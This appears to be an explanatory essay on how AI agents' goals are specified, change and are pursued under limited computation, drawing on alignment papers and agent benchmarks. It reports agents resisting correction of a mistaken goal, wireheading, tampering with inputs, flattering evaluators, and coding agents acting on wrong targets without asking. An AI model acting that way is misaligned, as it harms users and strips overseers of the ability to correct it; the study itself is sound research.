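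An assistant that judges everything by a person's initial values can still have an incentive to change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry, which changes his values, and keeps him there even though every further step scores −10 under his new values.

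The two most cautious notions avoid such results by restricting what the AI may do. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from changing how the person's values would have developed without it, which would also rule out much of what a tutor or therapy chatbot is for. ParetoUD allows influence that is acceptable under all the person's possible values, and picks a policy that no other permitted policy improves on. But Bob originally objected to every conspiracy theory, so in his case the AI may only leave him alone.

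A better formula may not remove this trade-off, because morally good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. Suppose a child hates her first piano lesson and loves every later one. Her ratings could match Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. The examples are small and show that each notion can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the AI knows how values change. Real systems would have to learn this, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the moral question would remain even with full knowledge.

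Carroll and colleagues connect these notions to existing methods. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks resembles optimising real-time reward, while reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles optimising final reward, because evaluators compare outputs after reading them. A language model trained on this feedback can score well by flattering the evaluator or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose values are changing, even without a general theory of how to do so.

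### Why an agent might protect its goal

An agent that can edit its own code can also change its own goal. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try not to, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent will resist changing its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's model, each action affects the world and also selects the utility function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use next.

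Suppose a booking agent scores each trip from 0 to 1 by how cheap it is, and averages 0.8. It could give itself a new utility function that scores every trip at 1. It would then have no reason to look for low fares, and its trips would average 0.3 by the old standard. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant score of $x$ per trip is worth $x/(1-0.9) = 10x$ in total. The three designs that Everitt and colleagues compare value the change as follows:

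| Design | How it evaluates the future | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 8 | 3 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the highest score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal under its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases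 value. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The hedonistic and ignorant designs don't try to protect their original goals, but neither would be a good booking agent. A hedonistic agent might end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. The realistic design avoids these failures, but if its designers specified the wrong utility function, it resists their attempts to correct it. If it learns its goal by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, it will also want to stop learning. An agent that has credences over a fixed goal doesn't have this incentive to stop learning, because new evidence changes its credences but not its utility function.

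Protecting a goal can even require an agent to change its later preferences. Everitt and colleagues assume a constant discount rate, so their realistic agent's future preferences agree with its present ones. An agent that discounts like the traveller with the voucher would want to rewrite itself today so that it waits for the 15 tomorrow, because a successor that discounted differently would better serve its present values.

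The theorem also concerns the agent's utility function as a whole. Thorstad makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. A booking agent might care about both saving money and following the traveller's latest instructions. If the traveller starts asking for comfort, keeping the concern for low fares would serve the first goal but frustrate the second, so what the agent does depends on how much weight each goal has.

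A designer could go further and give the agent a utility function that measures only how well it satisfies the traveller's current wishes. The utility function could then stay the same when the agent's assigned goal changed from cheap trips to comfortable ones. But such a function is close to real-time reward, so the agent would have a reason to steer her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

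All this applies to agents that know what their modifications will do. The theorem also does not rule out a realistic agent tampering with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that does not change its utility function but could still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

### Goals stated in concepts the agent abandons

An agent may become unable to apply its utility function even though the function hasn't changed. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its model of the world with a quantum one, the new model may not include atoms, in which case the goal assigns no utility to any state in that model.

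One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because its possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside, and the agent might manipulate the signal. He instead translates each state $s$ of the new model into a probability distribution $\phi$ over states $s'$ of the old one, and averages the old utilities:

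$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find $\phi$, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about how states change after each action and what the agent observes.

His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, then discovers there are five. It can tell when it is at either end, but the places in between look the same. The best translation between the old and new models, found in ten runs of a simple search program, matched the ends with the ends. It matched the second place of five with the second of four, the fourth with the third, and the middle place with the second or third at almost equal probability. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would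 expect.

This is an easy case, because the agent can recognise the place it wants. Suppose instead that its goal had been the third of four places. The same translation would give the fourth place of five a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. This is correct if the designers wanted it one step from the right end, but not if they wanted it third from the left. Those were the same place in the old corridor, so we cannot tell from the old utility function which they meant.

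De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same. He suggests that programmers could specify a range of possible models and translate the goal into each before switching the agent on. For goals meant to reflect human values, he proposes studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

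## How do vague goals become definite through deliberation and interaction?

De Blanc's corridor agent had a definite goal that became open to two readings only when the corridor changed, whereas the request "Book me a good trip" has many readings from the start. An agent in an assistance game assumes that one of these readings is right and that the traveller knows which. Some philosophers think the traveller may not know, because she still has to work out what would make the trip good.

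### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Many readers concluded that reasoning can only find means, a view Aurel Kolnai rejected in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76) that something can contribute to an end either as a means, as buying a ticket does for a good trip, or as part of the end, as arriving rested is part of what makes the trip good. Someone with a vague end therefore has to work out what would count as achieving it, which Wiggins describes as a search for the best specification.

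Henry Richardson built a full theory on this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying an end means adding clauses about what, when, where or how, so that whatever achieves the new end also achieves the old one. The traveller might specify "a good trip" as "a trip that leaves me fresh for my talk", and then as "arrive by four o'clock". If the nine-hour train leaves at eight in the morning, she has to fly. She reaches this decision without putting a dollar value on an hour, which illustrates Richardson's view that people can choose rationally between conflicting ends without a common scale for them.

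A multi-utility representation shows how this differs from learning. Suppose $w$ is the weight on thrift and $1-w$ the weight on comfort. The train then scores $8w + 3(1-w)$ and the flight $4w + 7(1-w)$, so the flight is better whenever $w$ is below 1/2. If the set includes every weight from 0 to 1, the train is better under some weights and the flight under others, so the traveller has a gap. If she decides that being fresh for her talk matters most and therefore limits $w$ to 0.3 or less, the flight is better under every remaining weight. In an assistance game, evidence would make some weights less credible. Here she rules them out by a decision, and none of them was the true weight beforehand. She can also reverse the decision. If the organisers cancel her talk, she still wants a good trip and can decide again what would make it good.

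Richardson holds that a specification must cohere with the traveller's other ends. Without this requirement, any specification would seem as good as any other, and she could equally decide that a good trip is one whose operator has a long name. To cohere, her ends should support and help explain one another, as well as not conflict. Being fresh for the talk fits her reason for travelling, while the operator's name has no connection with anything else she cares about.

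Coherence rules out silly specifications, but it may leave several sensible ones. A traveller might coherently save money on one trip to pay for another, or spend more to arrive rested. She could also make her ends cohere by abandoning whichever one conflicts with the rest. Richardson can answer that her existing ends count for something and that she needs a reason to drop one, but this doesn't guarantee a single result.

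The theory also leaves open who should specify the end. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people mostly give AI agents an end and some constraints and leave them to work out sub-goals and plans, whereas natural agents also revise their ends. When a request is vague, an agent cannot choose the means without also deciding what the end includes. The agent knows few of the traveller's other ends, so it cannot easily judge what coheres with them. It could propose "arrive by four, under $250" and let her accept or change it.

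### Plans that leave details for later

A specification doesn't need to cover everything at once. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave intentions their own role in practical reasoning, alongside beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains that plans in this theory are partial, in that they omit details and may leave open when some steps will happen. A traveller can plan to fly next Thursday without choosing a seat or deciding when to pack.

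Plans are also fairly stable, which saves effort. Once she has decided to fly, she needs to find a way to the airport and can ignore railway timetables. Someone with unlimited time would have less use for plans, because they could compare every option at each moment.

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents, which became known as IRMA. It belongs to the family of belief-desire-intention architectures. An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its current plans and a library of plans it knows how to carry out. It runs in a loop:

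1. The agent looks for ways to fill in its current plan and notices new opportunities.
2. A filter discards options that are incompatible with the plan.
3. Deliberation compares the remaining options and adds the chosen one to the plan as a new intention.

A second mechanism, the filter override, can send an incompatible option to deliberation anyway. The agent may still decide to keep its plan. If it chooses the new option, it also has to revise the rest of the plan, for instance by cancelling the airport taxi.

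Cariani focuses on when the override should trigger reconsideration. It has to take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. It will therefore sometimes be wrong, since an easy test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough on a single dimension, one the agent can assess with almost no effort.

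Suppose the booking agent plans to buy the $240 flight and will reconsider only if an alternative saves at least $100. A $60 train would make it reconsider, but it may then reject the train for arriving too late. A $170 flight at the same hour would not make it reconsider, even though it would have preferred that flight if it had deliberated. A lower threshold would lead the agent to consider the cheaper flight, but the agent would also reconsider more often without changing its plan.

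The best threshold depends on how quickly the world changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) studied this in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by filling holes. They found that agents that rarely reconsidered their plans did well when the grid changed slowly, while those that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast.

Language-model agents can stay committed to a task when they should stop. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B could hand a task to a human when something blocked its progress, but it did so in only 19.7% of runs with a persistent obstacle and usually finished without verifying its work. Even with all the evidence in its record, the model often failed to connect the separate failures and decide to stop.

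### Constructed and discovered preferences

Richardson's theory concerns how people ought to reason. Psychologists have found that people form preferences while answering questions about them. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, under a procedure that could lead to a real purchase.

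The digits affected the answers, although they are irrelevant to what a keyboard is worth. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people can have a firm sense of relative value but little idea of absolute value. An arbitrary number then sets the level, and later answers stay consistent with it.

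The economist Charles Plott defends a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. He thinks people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are, so their early choices look confused. Ariely and colleagues also tried to test this, in another experiment. People heard a sample of an unpleasant noise, considered a payment of 10 or 50 cents for listening to it, and then named their own price. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for more, even though they knew what they were pricing. Repeated experience did not remove the difference.

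However, the size of the effect is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the exercise with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak anchoring. The evidence better supports the claim that people sometimes construct a valuation on the spot than the claim that they have no stable valuations to discover.

Either way, a booking agent should be careful with its questions. If it asks a traveller "Would you pay $26 to save an hour?", the $26 may shape all her later answers. She might then consistently offer more to save two hours than one, and the agent would take this as a sign of a settled preference. It could check whether the starting number affects her answers by using $10 on one occasion and $50 on another. If Plott is right, this effect should shrink after a few trips.

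### Filling gaps with norms

An agent can fill some gaps in the traveller's instructions without asking her. If a site offers a student discount and she isn't a student, a human travel agent would not claim it for her, though she never forbade it. Hadfield and Koh take their comparison between a reward function and an incomplete contract from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. Employment contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room walks round a vase in the way, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same norms.

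In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning AI systems with norms rather than preferences. They argue that preferences are a poor target for an assistant with broad duties because people construct them from reasons and values, and because they change and vary with context. They would align each system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. Learning a reward function would still suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

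Someone who favours preferences can reply that an assistant's role includes finding out what its user wants, and that no norm of travel booking determines whether this traveller should pay $180 to save seven hours. Norms may matter only because people want others to follow them, in which case an agent that learned everyone's preferences would learn the norms too.

The first part of this reply seems right about the train and the flight, but the two approaches can still lead to different actions. The traveller may want the false discount but believe a good booking agent would refuse to claim it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to methods that treat a judgement about what a role requires as an overall preference. A preference-based agent could respect the difference if it gave weight to the airline's interests or to the traveller's view of the role, but its designers would have to decide how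 much weight to give them.

### Guessing when the instructions are incomplete

Language-model agents learn from a great deal of human text, so they might know when a colleague would ask and when a colleague would follow custom. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and writing six incomplete versions of each. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and runs its loop), for a total of 20,160 runs.

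| Problem with the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
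| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents sometimes asked questions, but nobody replied. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This assumes one answer would have restored all the missing information. The estimated gains are mostly small because the agents seldom asked. On the incomplete tasks, they asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

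When constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as usual but broke the rules almost every time. The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, some of which may be impossible to guess. Still, agents that filled gaps the way the worker with the boxes does would presumably have obeyed more of them.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied maintenance jobs in which a wrong guess does damage, such as deleting old branches of a codebase. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 jobs, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, the target and how far the effects of a mistake could reach. They switched off the step in which a person confirms each action. Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. When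 the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the target was described most vaguely.

Agents acted almost as often when the damage from a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in the off-switch game, where asking is more useful when a mistake would be worse. Asking a reliable traveller about the flight raised expected utility from 4 to 8 when the bad outcome was −20, but would have raised it only from 7.6 to 8 if the bad outcome had been −2. An agent that expected a question to reduce utility by 1 would ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

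Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% or 44.5%, depending on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one harness as in another. Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models and did not include the strongest ones available.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action did. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target leaves an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete. When the intended action is vague, the agent has nothing so specific to ask about. This is the kind of gap Wiggins and Richardson had in mind.

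### Committing too early

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why models guess. The experiment used shortened versions of 500 software bug reports and gave a simulated user the full versions. Most models asked the user questions only when the prompt required it. With that requirement, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The models also had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so failing to ask was only part of the problem.

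Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models instructions piece by piece. In one conversation, the simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes as they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average scores fell from 90% when models got the whole instruction at the start to 65% when they got it in pieces. In Bratman's terms, the models filled in the plan too soon and reconsidered it too little. They tended to assume missing details early, offer a full answer, and then rely on that answer after new facts had contradicted it.

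### The cost of asking

Agents that ask questions more often do not always benefit more. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, chosen partly because leading models could solve the complete versions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions without the tool and 78% with it. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet both gained 32 percentage points. *LHAW* also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than no mention at all, because agents confidently picked a file. This may explain why the estimated benefit of answers in *AM-Bench* was much larger for missing goals than for ambiguous ones.

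Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. When the prompt described the user as waiting to help, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and the answers raised its average progress by 25.6 percentage points. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that training improved both the questions and the success rate of a model with 32 billion parameters, and that the gains carried over between programming and database tasks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every request or ask vague questions. They instead reward a question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct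 answer:

$$\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{request, reply}) - \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{request})$$

A separate reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark which requests are ambiguous.

This training needs a correct answer that exists before the conversation starts. The experiments with simulated users also need one, because researchers began with complete instructions and removed parts. Both therefore deal with recovering a goal that someone already has. A traveller who is still deciding what she wants has no complete instruction to recover, and a question that helps her decide would get no credit under this formula.

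Records of real use suggest that agents often help people choose between specifications. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude Code paused its work, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. When users interrupted it, they supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases and changed the requirements in 5%. Claude itself classified the reasons for these pauses and interruptions, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

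## How do limits on computation change the model?

Even with a complete and stable goal, the booking agent might be unable to compare every combination of trains, flights and hotels before the fares change. The standard theory leaves this problem out. Its ideal agent obeys the laws of probability, so it is certain of everything that follows from what it knows. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, imagines an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic, so an ideal agent would collect the money, but most people would not. Storage is also a problem. An agent with beliefs about just 50 independent statements may need a separate probability for each of the 2<sup>50</sup> ways they could be true or false, which is more than a quadrillion numbers.

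Plans save an agent some deliberation, as Bratman argued, but the agent still has to make the plans. Models of bounded rationality, meaning decision-making under limits on time, information or computation, differ in their standard for a good decision.

### Searching until something is good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned economists' traditional assumption of an "economic man" who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time, and take the first that meets it.

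Suppose each trip the booking agent looks at would save the traveller between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each look costs her $2 in delay. If the agent has found a trip that saves $80, another look has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one, which would save $10 more on average. The expected gain is $2, the same as the cost of looking, so the agent should accept the first trip that saves at least $80. It will look at five trips on average and accept one that saves about $90, for a net gain of $80. An agent that always compared 20 trips and took the best would have a net gain of only about $55.

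In this example, an expected utility maximiser would satisfice once searching has a cost. However, the agent must know the range of savings in advance to make this calculation. An agent without that knowledge could raise its aspiration level when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find, as Simon suggested.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that satisficing describes many people and firms well but gives designers little general guidance, because the aspiration level is the only part of the agent's design that can vary. Their own standard, bounded optimality, is one of four they compare. It moves the choice from the agent to its designer, who must decide which program to install.

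| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best act at every instant | Choosing takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the act that was best when it started thinking | A chess program might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Do the best possible thinking for each decision | Working out what to think about can be harder than the decision |
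| Bounded optimality | Run the best program for its machine | Someone has to find that program |

If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is a program's expected utility on that machine in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Some program always meets this standard. Of all the chess programs that fit in eight megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected tournament results, although nobody knows which.

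Russell and Subramanian find such programs for simple tasks, including a machine that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. In one example, a machine has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always at ten seconds, the machine should run only the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.21 on average. The five-second procedure is worth 0.25 on average, and no sequence of the three does better.

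The utility function in this model is the designer's, and the program does not have to represent it. On a slow enough machine, the best program for booking good trips might just take the top result, so an agent's assigned and behavioural goals can differ even if its designer made no mistake.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to people. Infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour, so the paper narrows the options by assuming that the mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. A researcher specifies a task and the mind's constraints, derives the best strategy under those constraints, and compares it with what people do. This can explain some apparent errors as sensible shortcuts.

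Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from recommending resource-rational analysis as a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. The distinction also matters for AI agents, because a researcher who can choose the constraints freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Calling an agent resource-rational is therefore informative only if someone measures its constraints independently.

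### Deriving logit choice

Another way to model limited thinking is to charge an agent for departing from its habits. Let $p_0$ be a default policy, which gives the probability that the agent would choose each option without further thought, and let $p$ be the policy it adopts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

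Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, interprets it as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects one distribution when the samples come from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The agent maximises its expected utility minus a price for this divergence:

$$\sum_x p(x)\, U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The higher $\beta$ is, the less a departure costs. To find the best policy, define

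$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{\beta U(y)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $U(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \log Z\right]$. Substituting this for $U(x)$ turns the agent's objective into

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is smallest when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best policy. Under this policy, known as logit choice, the agent chooses better options more often but not always, and the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their utilities.

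Suppose the flight has a utility of 1, the train has a utility of 0, and the default is even. The agent's objective then takes these values:

| Chance of choosing the flight | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 73% | 0.620 | 0.709 |
| 99.3% | 0.340 | 0.863 |
| 100% | 0.307 | 0.861 |

The best policy chooses the flight 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 5$. If the default gives the flight only a 10% chance, the agent chooses the flight 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, although it still values the flight more.

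Some researchers use the formula to model a decision-maker's mistakes, including when they fit it to the choices of language models. Developers who train language models on human feedback often use the same objective, with a predicted human rating as $U$ and the model before this stage of training as $p_0$. The penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour.

The derivation takes the default as given. Rational inattention, a theory the economist Christopher Sims developed in 2003, offers an explanation of where it comes from. The agent does not know the value of each option, and it chooses what to find out. The effort this takes is proportional to how much the agent expects its uncertainty to fall. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proved that such an agent follows the same formula, where $p_0(x)$ is now the share of all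 situations in which it chooses $x$. An agent that expects trains to suit most travellers will therefore learn less about flights, and will book trains for some travellers who should fly.

Their model also corrects a known fault in ordinary logit choice. Suppose a site lists one train and one flight of equal utility, then lists the same flight again under a partner airline's name. If the default probabilities are equal across the three listings, ordinary logit choice raises the flight's share from a half to two-thirds. In their model, an inattentive agent that knows the two listings are the same flight treats them as one option.

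### Goals as probability distributions

Levine compares two views of agency. In the standard view, from economics, an agent maximises expected utility. In the view from theoretical neuroscience, an agent has a goal distribution $g$, which gives a high probability to the observations it wants to receive. For example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C will find cold surprising and put on a coat.

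It is easy to translate between the two views. If $x_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, a goal distribution corresponds to the utility function

$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

If the traveller's goal distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to arriving rested and 0.1 to arriving tired, the corresponding utilities are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −2.30. Conversely, any bounded utility function over observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution, plus a constant.

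The neuroscience view also makes two allowances for limited computation. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is often too expensive, so the agent picks the closest approximation from a family of simpler beliefs. And when it scores a policy, it gives direct credit for information:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

The agent prefers policies $\pi$ with a low score. The first sum is its expected surprise relative to its goal, and the second is how much it expects to learn from each observation about the hidden state of the world, $z_t$. An expected utility maximiser would check an airline's punctuality record only if it calculated that the answer might improve its decision. This agent values the information for its own sake, which saves planning but could lead it to collect facts that make no difference to its decision.

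In logit choice, the policy $p^*$ is a probability distribution, and the agent does best by matching it. If $p^*$ gives the flight 73% and the train 27%, an agent that minimises its divergence from $p^*$ books the flight 73% of the time. An agent that uses $p^*$ as $g$ and minimises only expected surprise books the flight every time, because the flight is the least surprising outcome. Anyone who describes a goal as a distribution must therefore specify whether the agent should reproduce the distribution or seek its most probable outcome.

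A goal written as a single distribution is still definite, because the distribution gives every observation a number. It therefore ranks every pair of observations and leaves no preferential gaps. It also defines the goal by what the agent perceives. De Blanc rejected defining goals this way because the agent might manipulate its own inputs.

### Quantilizers

Logit choice stays close to its default policy only if the utilities are moderate. Suppose the default policy copies experienced travel agents, and one in 10,000 of their bookings exploits a loophole that makes the fare tiny but gets the traveller banned by the airline. If ordinary bookings have utilities between 0 and 1, but a flaw in the scoring gives the loophole a utility of 20, an agent using logit choice at $\beta = 1$ will pick the loophole more than 99.9% of the time.

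Jessica Taylor proposed a safer rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, and samples from what remains. With $q$ = 0.1, the booking agent makes a random choice from the best-scoring tenth of what experienced travel agents would do. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. For any harm $c(x) \ge 0$, this gives

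$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } q} p_0(x)\, c(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[c]$$

Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times its usual level, even if nobody can identify the harm in advance. The agent exploits the loophole in at most one in 1,000 bookings, however highly those bookings score. Lowering $q$ to 0.01 would restrict the agent to better-scoring bookings, but raise the limit to one in 100.

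The rule suits developers who can assign a goal but do not trust that they have stated it correctly. Its protection depends on the trusted distribution. If the rare booking did catastrophic damage, one in 1,000 might still be far too many. The limit also weakens if the agent applies the rule separately to each step of a task. Ten steps with $q$ = 0.1 could make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely, whereas sampling a whole plan at once would make it at most ten times as likely.

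### When the agent can't work out the answer

In all these models, the agent or its designer can work out how good an option is, though doing so uses resources. Sometimes no realistic amount of computation is enough. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit. If nobody can do that, or predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

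The agent can't simply assign the digit a probability of one half and apply the usual rules to all its beliefs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we cannot expect estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

Oesterheld and colleagues instead describe how an agent should learn over a long series of decisions. In each one, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

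- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

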